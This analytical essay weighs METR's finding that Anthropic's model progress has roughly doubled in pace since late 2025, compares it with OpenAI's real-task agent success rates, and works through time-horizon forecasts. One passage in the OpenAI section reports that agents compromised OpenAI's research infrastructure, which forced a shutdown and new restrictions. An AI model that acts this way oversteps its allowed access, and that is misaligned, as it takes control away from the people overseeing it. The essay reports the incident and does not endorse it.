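Anthropic had already published its own ratios in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to including newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

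The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, respectively. Including them adds several months to a period only a year long, and their scores are high enough to make the trend line steeper.

The rise in the estimates from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 is weak evidence that the pace is still increasing. If the pace had jumped once in October 2025 and then held steady, each new model would have made the estimate more precise without pushing it in a particular direction. But the three estimates share most of their data, the first is only a lower bound, and all three lie inside METR's confidence interval.

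METR dates unreleased models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees, which, as Brinsa explains, puts them on the same timeline as the models the public eventually got. Mixing different kinds of dates would distort the trend. At 29 points a year, dating a model two months too early relative to the others puts it almost five points too far above the trend line.

METR's November update on public models can't confirm the higher ratio, because the models that raise it from 1.7 to 1.9 are not public.

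### A jump with Mythos, or a steeper trend?

Claude Mythos Preview stood out as soon as Anthropic described it in the spring of 2026. Todd calculated from the AECI that it represented about six months of progress in only two. He considered four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic had been behind on the index and was catching up.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not repeat at the same rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large.
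- AI systems were learning general skills for long tasks, which would make progress on such tasks superexponential.
- AI assistance had made Anthropic's researchers fast enough to triple the pace of progress.

In May, Todd thought the first two were the most plausible, because a single model can hardly change a trend. The later models allow a better test.

A one-time jump can produce a ratio above one even if the underlying pace doesn't change. Todd estimates that Mythos is about four months ahead of the old trend, or five points at 15 points a year. Suppose Anthropic released models at even intervals for a year, with one five-point jump and no change in the underlying pace. The jump would raise the slope of a fitted straight line most if it came in the middle of the year, adding 7.5 points a year. The ratio would then be 22.5 / 15, or 1.5. A jump of this size could therefore account for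 the lower end of METR's interval, but a ratio of 1.9 would need a jump of about nine points.

The models after Mythos Preview continued to improve quickly. In dprkay's charts, the Mythos line rises by 27 to 29 points a year, which a single earlier jump cannot explain. According to thezvi, the unreleased models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a one-time step in an otherwise unchanged pace, though one can still argue this from the public models alone. dprkay guessed which unreleased models belong to the Mythos family, since METR gives only codenames.

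A jump combined with a steeper slope fits well. When dprkay allows for a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster period ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from using the model, raises this to 1.69. Both figures are below METR's 1.9 because the jump accounts for some of the rise.

Leaving out the Mythos models doesn't remove the acceleration either. The remaining models, mostly from the Opus family, improve even faster after the break, at 34.8 points a year. Mythos could still be the cause, because Anthropic could have used it to train the smaller Opus models through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Opus would then improve quickly for a while as it caught up with Mythos. If both trends continued, Opus would soon overtake Mythos, so at least one trend has to change.

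### How Anthropic can speed up while the industry does not

The industry-wide ECI has risen 14 to 15 points a year since late 2024, with no visible change in pace in autumn 2025. Anthropic's models could still have improved much faster, because the industry trend follows only the best model at each date, whichever company made it.

Suppose one company leads with 150 points and gains 15 a year. A rival has 140 points and has just doubled its pace from 12 to 24 points a year. The rival gains nine points a year on the leader, so it needs about 13 months to catch up. Until then, the industry record keeps rising at 15 points a year despite the rival's speedup. After that, the record rises at 24 points a year if the rival keeps its pace.

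Todd's evidence in May had a similar problem. He thought two indices disagreed about Mythos, which was well ahead of trend on the AECI but on trend on an estimate of its ECI score. A reader pointed out that the ECI estimate was just the AECI score converted to the ECI scale, so the same result was far above Anthropic's earlier trend and close to the industry's.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, turns this into a rival explanation of METR's finding. When the industry trend roughly doubled its slope in 2024, the change came from OpenAI's models, which then took the lead. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. Their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and the ordinary ECI shows this without any unreleased models. So each company sped up once, and the frontier has not doubled its pace twice. On this account, Anthropic's acceleration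 could be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

The timing complicates this explanation, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its trend changed. The explanation works only if the gain came from expanding this kind of training, not from introducing it. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule that out, because Anthropic could have moved a larger share of its compute to reinforcement learning while the total grew no faster than before. That would also limit how long the gain can last, and dprkay suspects the share is already too high to double again.

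Scores on the public ECI support a smaller acceleration than METR's main estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) scores about 150, and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) scores 164. The rate rose from 14 points a year between the first two to 18 between the last two, a ratio of 1.3. This comparison is fragile because Claude Opus 4.5 came out shortly after METR's break, and its score may already reflect the faster pace. If Anthropic's best model had scored 148 at the end of October 2025, the ratio would be 1.45.

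METR got a similar figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise only makes up for that and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case comparing them with other companies' models understates Anthropic's progress. These explanations call for opposite corrections, and METR does not choose between them.

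If Anthropic keeps improving at nearly twice its old pace and takes a lasting lead, the industry record will have to rise faster too, so the industry trend will eventually provide a test of the speed-up. As of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still held the record, which was rising at its old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models could change that once they or their successors are public.

### A slow start, easier targets and more money

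An unusually low earlier growth rate would also raise the ratio, and METR lists low growth between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. The public scores suggest that this effect is only moderate. Anthropic's scores rose by 14 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5, while the industry record rose by 15.5 points a year after April 2024. Using the industry's pace as Anthropic's baseline would lower METR's ratio from 1.9 to about 1.7. The effect would be larger if Claude Opus 4.5 belongs to the faster period.

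The AECI might also be rising faster because Anthropic has become better at training for the kind of task it measures. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautions the acceleration may be limited to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to messier work. Tuning to benchmarks raises the ratio only if the amount of tuning has increased since October 2025, because a constant amount would affect both slopes. No public evidence measures whether it has increased. But METR also notes that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

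Many of the AECI's benchmarks are also close to saturation, and dprkay suspects that such indices tend to produce straight lines, because people build new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do.

Higher spending is harder to rule out as a cause of the acceleration than it first appears. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's training compute could still have grown at its usual rate and kept improving its models, but that growth would be part of both slopes and could not explain the difference between them.

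dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows 1.5-fold to twofold a year. Steady growth at that rate would not explain a change of pace either, but Anthropic may have hired faster as it became richer. Todd estimates that its revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring; one called it the biggest factor in the speed-up, and the other put it among the two biggest.

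### How much of it did AI cause?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If progress is now twice as fast as before, removing AI's 80% share of the increase would leave it 1.2 times as fast. AI assistance would therefore speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 / 1.2). The true factor would be somewhat higher, because AI already gave some help before October 2025.

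*Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR compares the current pace with the past pace, which includes the effect of hiring and everything else that has changed. Both claims can be true, because progress can be twice as fast as before while AI's own contribution is still below a factor of two.

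According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version of the August report, which had a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

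The case for AI as the main cause rests partly on ruling out other causes. A lasting change of pace requires some input to grow faster than before, and METR could exclude training compute. There is also a plausible mechanism in METR's interviews, where one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of those experiments with AI assistance. Anthropic's staff described AI mainly as an assistant. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

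None of this is decisive, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI. One researcher told METR that they favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

METR also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. If AI now accounts for 80% of the acceleration, either those other causes have faded or the pace has risen further during 2026. dprkay thinks a further rise is more likely, with progress about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and about twice as fast only recently. METR says its own estimate might be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have increased again. A doubling time that fell in late 2025 and again during 2026 would be close to superexponential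 growth, but there are too few public data points to show two separate changes within a year.

### What staff surveys can show

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR estimates. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, they voted with emoji and estimated on average that the most capable internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold. That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence.

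Even accurate answers would not translate directly into faster progress. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. Todd assumes that making researchers 1.6 times as productive speeds up progress only about 1.2-fold, because progress also needs inputs such as computing power. If progress always rises with a fixed power of productivity, this implies:

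speed-up of progress ≈ (speed-up of researchers)^0.39

The answers are probably also too high. Todd points to a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the true gain at about 1.6-fold. The table shows the formula's results for the answers as given, and then for the answers raised to the power 0.34, which reduces 4 to 1.6 to match Greenblatt's estimate.

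| Model | Speed-up reported by staff | Implied speed-up of progress, at face value | Implied speed-up of progress, after Greenblatt's discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 (median) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 (geometric mean) | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Most capable internal model, October 2026 | About 12 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

For METR's attribution to hold, AI must be speeding up progress about 1.7-fold today, which is between the two results for October. The surveys are therefore compatible with METR's view, but applying Greenblatt's discount would give AI much less credit. Claude Opus 4.6 came out four months after the trend changed, and in either column the gain from it is too small to explain a near-doubling of the pace. This agrees with METR's view that something else contributed heavily at first.

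The rise in the answers might be more informative than their level, since a constant tendency to exaggerate would inflate every poll similarly. But the polls used different averages and perhaps different respondents, and people who have just received a better model may be especially impressed by it.

METR had criticised Anthropic's surveys before. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to a survey's small sample, question framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It gave little weight to either that survey, which supported a reassuring conclusion, or the Slack polls, which point to a dramatic speed-up.

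### What Anthropic withheld, and its reply

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which could redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was able to state its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted evidence. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

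METR published the AECI trend, so outsiders such as dprkay could redraw it and test other explanations. The redactions prevent them from checking how much of the acceleration came from AI. That would require knowing how much faster algorithms improved and how much hiring contributed, and Anthropic withheld its estimates of algorithmic progress. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

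Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

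Both of Anthropic's reasons suggest that the withheld evidence describes real improvements in how the company trains models, since a competitor would have little use for a list of statistical quirks. The reasons don't show whether AI or people produced those improvements.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed already.

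McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where the company stands against its safety policy. Naam, also writing in November, complained that Anthropic had so far released less detailed data than OpenAI on how its models perform in real work.

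## Does real work show the same pace?

During 2026, the AI agents that OpenAI's researchers use improved on tasks of two to eight hours about as fast as METR's trend since 2023 would predict. Naam, however, also using OpenAI's data, argues that the tasks AI can reliably do in real work are more than 30 times shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening. The two results are compatible because they use different success rates and cover different months.

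### How OpenAI counts a success

In September 2026, OpenAI published coding agents' success rates for January to July on tasks from its research staff, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The tasks came up in the course of the staff's work and were not designed as a test. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a human would take.

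OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, the classifier marked a fifth of the tasks as uncertain and 46% of the rest as successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. But the trend would be wrong only if the share of uncertain outcomes, or the success rate among them, changed over time.

The September figures also include successes in which a researcher helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. In its November update, OpenAI estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own. This is closer to METR's tests, in which agents get no help. According to Naam, the update also changed the method, so joining the two series would be a mistake.

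| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Gain in log-odds | Gain per year at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.05 | 1.8 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.28 | 2.2 |

On METR's tasks, a doubling time of 131 days corresponds to a gain of 1.5 to 1.9 in log-odds per year. By this measure, OpenAI's agents improved at least as fast on real work, if the October tasks were about as hard as the March tasks.

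### Two horizons from the same data

Each month's two success rates also give a rough time horizon. The calculation below assumes that every task in a group takes the group's geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and draws a logistic curve through the two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 154 |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 570 |

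The 50% horizon grew at a pace close to METR's, while the 80% horizon hardly grew at all. The agents' odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length. This flattening pushed the 80% point toward shorter tasks and cancelled most of the gain in the 80% horizon.

The 80% figures are very fragile because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group. If the October success rate on tasks of four to eight hours had been 30% instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper, giving an 80% horizon of 36 minutes and a doubling time of 143 days. A worse result on long tasks would have made progress at the 80% level look four times as fast. Naam could estimate the 80% horizon better from the success rates for shorter tasks in OpenAI's charts.

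OpenAI's benchmark scores rose at a fairly ordinary pace over a similar period. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 14 points a year since late 2024. Using the rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling, OpenAI's rate gives a doubling time of 111 days. The doubling time calculated from real tasks is somewhat longer, at 154 days, but the uncertainty in both figures could easily explain the difference.

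### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's data imply because he adjusts for failures the model didn't cause, such as those due to ambiguous or unsolvable requests or errors in the agents' tools.

The Google figure comes from a chart that the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show how fast the horizon is growing. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it does find that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved.

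Naam then uses the ECI scores of these companies' models to estimate their 80% horizons on METR's measure. He gets roughly 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times the OpenAI figure, and roughly 6 hours for Google, which is 41 times the Google figure. Both estimates are well above the four hours he reads from METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview.

Some of the gap comes from whose time is used to measure task length, because experts in a project work much faster than METR's testers. Naam puts this difference at up to a factor of ten and correctly points out that this is too small to explain a 33-fold gap. A factor of ten would still explain about two thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale, leaving a factor of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google. However, OpenAI's September post defines task length only as the time "a human" would take. If the estimates refer to a capable newcomer rather than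 one of OpenAI's own researchers, this correction doesn't apply.

Using the 80% horizon also widens the gap. In the rough calculation above, OpenAI's 50% horizon in October was eight times as long as its 80% horizon, whereas the usual ratio on METR's tasks is four to six. Random errors in the estimated task lengths could have flattened the curve, as they may have done for the office tasks. At the 50% level, METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is at least seven times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. OpenAI's researchers were probably using stronger models by October, so a like-for-like gap would be larger, but a difference in human speed could explain much of it.

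### A gap in level and a gap in pace

Even if the 33-fold gap is real, the horizons for real work and the benchmark could be growing at the same rate, as could those for software and visual computer use. If both horizons double every 131 days, real work stays about 22 months behind the benchmark. A constant difference between experts and METR's testers also leaves the growth rate unchanged. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon make up even a hundredfold gap, which takes about seven doublings.

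His argument therefore depends on the claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew "dramatically more slowly" between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period for testing this. Over that time, the horizon would grow 1.9-fold with a doubling time of 131 days and 1.5-fold with METR's original 212 days, a difference smaller than the error in many individual horizon estimates.

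Nobody has measured the benchmark side of the comparison for those months either. METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are too far apart to help, so Naam compares real tasks with an extrapolation. If the real-work horizon falls behind the extrapolation, that could be because the extrapolation is too steep. Naam's warning to forecasters would then be justified, but his data wouldn't show that progress on benchmarks and progress on real work have diverged.

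A small rise in the share of impossible tasks could also hide most of the expected growth. If agents can't complete 12% of tasks for reasons unrelated to their ability, they must succeed at 91% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the impossible share rises to 15%, they must succeed at 94% of the others. The required odds of success rise from 10:1 to 16:1, which, on a curve as steep as METR's, shortens the 80% horizon by about 0.8 doublings. Four months of growth at 131 days per doubling would add only 0.9 doublings. Naam's adjustment addresses this problem, but it gives the right growth rate only if the impossible share is accurate for each month.

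OpenAI's working conditions changed during the same period. On 20 July, the company temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with significant additional restrictions, and teams had to reorganise their workflows. An agent with less access may fail at a task that an equally capable agent could do in June.

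### Harder tasks, or better-chosen ones

As agents improve, researchers give them different work. OpenAI wrote in September that staff were increasingly delegating longer, higher-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length partly corrects for this change, but two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for AI.

In OpenAI's November data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models. iXBT also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure from August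 to October.

With differences this large, a shift in the mix of tasks can hide real progress. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and inference code, in equal amounts. At the published rates, agents succeed at 52% of tasks overall. If agents then improve by ten percentage points on both, but monitoring falls from half of the tasks to just under a third, the overall success rate is still 52%.

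A change in the mix of tasks can also create the appearance of progress. If the success rate stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for everything else, raising monitoring's share of tasks from zero to 39% would lift the overall rate from 25% to 46%. That is almost exactly the rise OpenAI reports for tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate.

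The evidence conflicts on whether the mix of tasks became easier or harder. In January, the agents mainly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. A shift towards this work would make progress look faster than it was, which weakens the argument that harder tasks held the measured rate down. But OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, and a long monitoring session can use many tokens while counting as one task. Tasks also became longer and higher-level, which suggests the mix became harder.

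The kinds of tasks researchers gave agents probably changed a lot in the months that Naam examines, whatever the direction of the change, because researchers began using agents so much more. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' total working time. By mid-August it was 3.1 times the researchers' working time. The median researcher's daily usage, at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October.

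### Would the people in charge accept the work?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines a different gap between tests and real work. It uses a fixed set of tasks, which avoids the problem of a shifting mix. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, which uses an automatic test to check whether a code change works. METR recruited four active maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

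The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each AI model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic test. The maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test's. Their reasons for rejecting changes ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or did not fix the problem.

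METR does not take this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change. Better instructions might also prevent many of the complaints about style.

The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores (standard error 5.5), but METR calls this difference only suggestive. Among only the models that led the field when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

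A slower rise in the percentage of changes that maintainers accept than in the percentage that pass the automatic test would not necessarily mean that useful work is falling behind. On the study's 95 problems, the number of passing changes rose from 30 for the oldest model to 63 for the newest, or about 27 percentage points a year. If maintainers had always accepted half of the passing changes, the acceptance rate would have risen about 14 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, even with no change in the quality of the passing code. The observed difference is smaller. METR also found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which the automatic test does not measure.

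The study therefore gives strong evidence that tests overstate how much finished work AI delivers, but very little that they overstate how fast AI is improving. Its newest model dates from September 2025, so it doesn't cover the period that Naam examines.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would apply the same idea to OpenAI's work. The company could save samples of tasks from March and October, along with the code and tools available at each time, and give both samples to the models from both months. The table shows how this and other data would bear on each explanation for slow growth in the real-work horizon.

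| Possible explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is improving slowly at real work | Old and new models on the same real tasks | New models do only slightly better |
| Researchers delegate harder tasks | Old and new models on the same real tasks | New models do much better, although the overall success rate is flat |
| More requests are unclear or impossible | Human review of a sample of failures from each month | The share of such requests rises |
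| Experts are faster than METR's testers | Timed attempts by insiders and newcomers on the same tasks | The ratio changes with task length; a constant ratio affects only the level |
| The benchmark extrapolation is too steep | METR's tests on the models that OpenAI's researchers used | Horizons shorter than the ECI conversion predicts |

Saved tasks are also an imperfect test, because newer models may have trained on the solutions. It would be easier for OpenAI to publish monthly success rates for each combination of task type and length, so that outsiders could recalculate the trend with the mix of tasks held constant.

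## What do the competing estimates imply for forecasts?

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings beyond that, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4. Multiplying the number of doublings by a doubling time gives a forecast date. The table uses METR's doubling times for models since 2024 (89 days), since 2023 (131 days) and since 2019 (207 days, from the revised paper). The last row uses the 125-year time horizon that Moss took from the forecasting group AI Futures, counted here in working years.

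| 50% time horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | November 2027 | September 2028 | April 2030 |
| 125 years (250,000 hours) | 14.3 | August 2029 | March 2031 | March 2034 |

Each doubling adds 118 days to the gap between the fastest and slowest forecasts. The gap is 15 months for a one-month horizon, 29 months for a one-year horizon, and more than four and a half years for the last row.

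The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or 16 months at 131 days per doubling. This uncertainty matters about as much as the choice of doubling time for the one-month forecast, but less for longer horizons.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes every forecast date later. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, it lags by 2.3 doublings, or ten months at 131 days each. Starting from a fitted line instead of the newest model can add to the delay, because Claude Opus 4.6 lies above most of the fitted lines. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) extended a trend line for the 80% horizon with a doubling time of 125 days and projected that the horizon would reach one month in February 2029.

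The dates also apply only to tasks like METR's. AI systems may already have passed the one-month mark on software tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations in which AI systems completed work that would take people months to years, using only moderately sophisticated supporting software.

### If each doubling takes less time than the last

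Suppose that the first doubling takes d days and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

d + dr + dr² + … + drⁿ⁻¹ = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, r is 0.9 and n doublings take 10 × d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total time never exceeds ten times the length of the first doubling, and the projected horizon becomes infinite by then. The next table starts from the same 12-hour horizon in February 2026.

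| First doubling | One month | One year | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2026 | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| 131 days | April 2027 | January 2028 | September 2029 |
| 207 days | December 2027 | February 2029 | October 2031 |

With shrinking doubling times, the time horizon would reach one month only two to four months earlier than with constant ones. But even the slowest of the shrinking curves would reach an infinite horizon more than two years before a curve with a constant 207-day doubling time reached 125 years.

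Small changes in r move the final date by years. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10% less, the total time for all doublings rises from ten to twenty times the length of the first. With a first doubling of 131 days, the date at which the horizon becomes infinite moves from September 2029 to April 2033. Yet after four doublings the two curves are about five weeks apart, a gap far too small for METR to detect.

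AI Futures' forecasting model has a similar parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a LessWrong post, reports that with the default settings, a value of 0.92 gives superintelligence in July 2034, while a value of 1, which means no change in difficulty, gives a date after 2045. In its January 2026 note, METR warns that this one parameter can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to set it.

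### Do very long horizons have to arrive this way?

The main argument for superexponential growth, from Kwa and colleagues, is that an AI able to do everything human experts can do would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential*, another LessWrong post, objects that this argument somewhat begs the question, because it starts by assuming that such an AI will arrive. If exponential growth cannot produce one, that could equally be a reason to think the current path doesn't lead there. The post also questions whether a superintelligence's horizon must be infinite. A superintelligence could succeed at half of the well-specified tasks that would take a person a million years, and an exponential trend would take a long time to reach that horizon.

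*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* raises a different objection. Suppose an AI occasionally makes an error it can't recover from, at a rate of ε per hour of human work. Its chance of finishing a task of length t without such an error is roughly

P(success) = e^(−εt)

If an AI system makes errors at a constant rate of ε per hour, and any error fails the task, its 50% horizon is ln 2 / ε hours. A 12-hour horizon corresponds to an error rate of 5.8% per hour, and a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours) to 0.035%. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, which becomes infinite only if the rate falls to zero. If random slips limit AI systems, reducing the error rate by a constant percentage each year produces ordinary exponential growth in the horizon.

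METR's results don't fit a constant error rate very well. Such a rate would make the 50% horizon 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but METR usually finds a ratio of four to six. Random errors should also produce mixed results when a model repeats a task, but 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures. Most failures therefore seem to come from a model's inability to do the task rather than from random errors. The horizon's growth could still accelerate as models learn to do these tasks, though random errors could become the limit on much longer ones.

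Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that once AI agents reliably do 80-hour tasks, the length of a project might hardly matter, because some agents could manage it while others do the pieces. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a team can divide a month-long project, and almost always divides one that takes years. Cotra doubts that dividing projects among agents will work completely, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

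*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* finds this plausible for real work but points out that METR's tasks resemble job trials more than jobs. A person who does well in a week-long trial will usually do well in the job, but AI systems already pass many trials for jobs they can't do. They might therefore reach a one-week horizon on METR's tasks well before they can do a week of real work, in which case any acceleration would start later than the chart suggests.

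Under METR's definition, work that splits easily into pieces doesn't count as a long task, so AI teams could take over large projects while their time horizon grew no faster than before. Cotra reports a colleague's proposal to measure long tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. On that scale, growth might stay exponential even if the horizon measured in one person's time rose sharply.

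### Can the pace since 2024 last?

The faster dates all assume that the growth of the past two years will continue. Those who doubt this often argue that the growth came from a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning. A developer that devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can raise that share tenfold and then tenfold again, but no further. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. Kwa and colleagues already raised the possibility of a one-time boost, and dprkay suspects that Anthropic has little room left to increase the share.

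Even a temporary speedup would make later milestones arrive earlier. If the horizon doubled every 89 days until the end of 2026 and every 207 days after that, the horizon would reach a working year in February 2029. That is 15 months later than if the fast pace continued, but 14 months earlier than if the horizon had doubled every 207 days all along. So far, there is no sign of such a slowdown in the ECI.

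Growth in total compute could also slow down. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what would happen. They treat the horizon as a function of effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by an algorithmic efficiency A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need their own compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. In this model, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

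growth of horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

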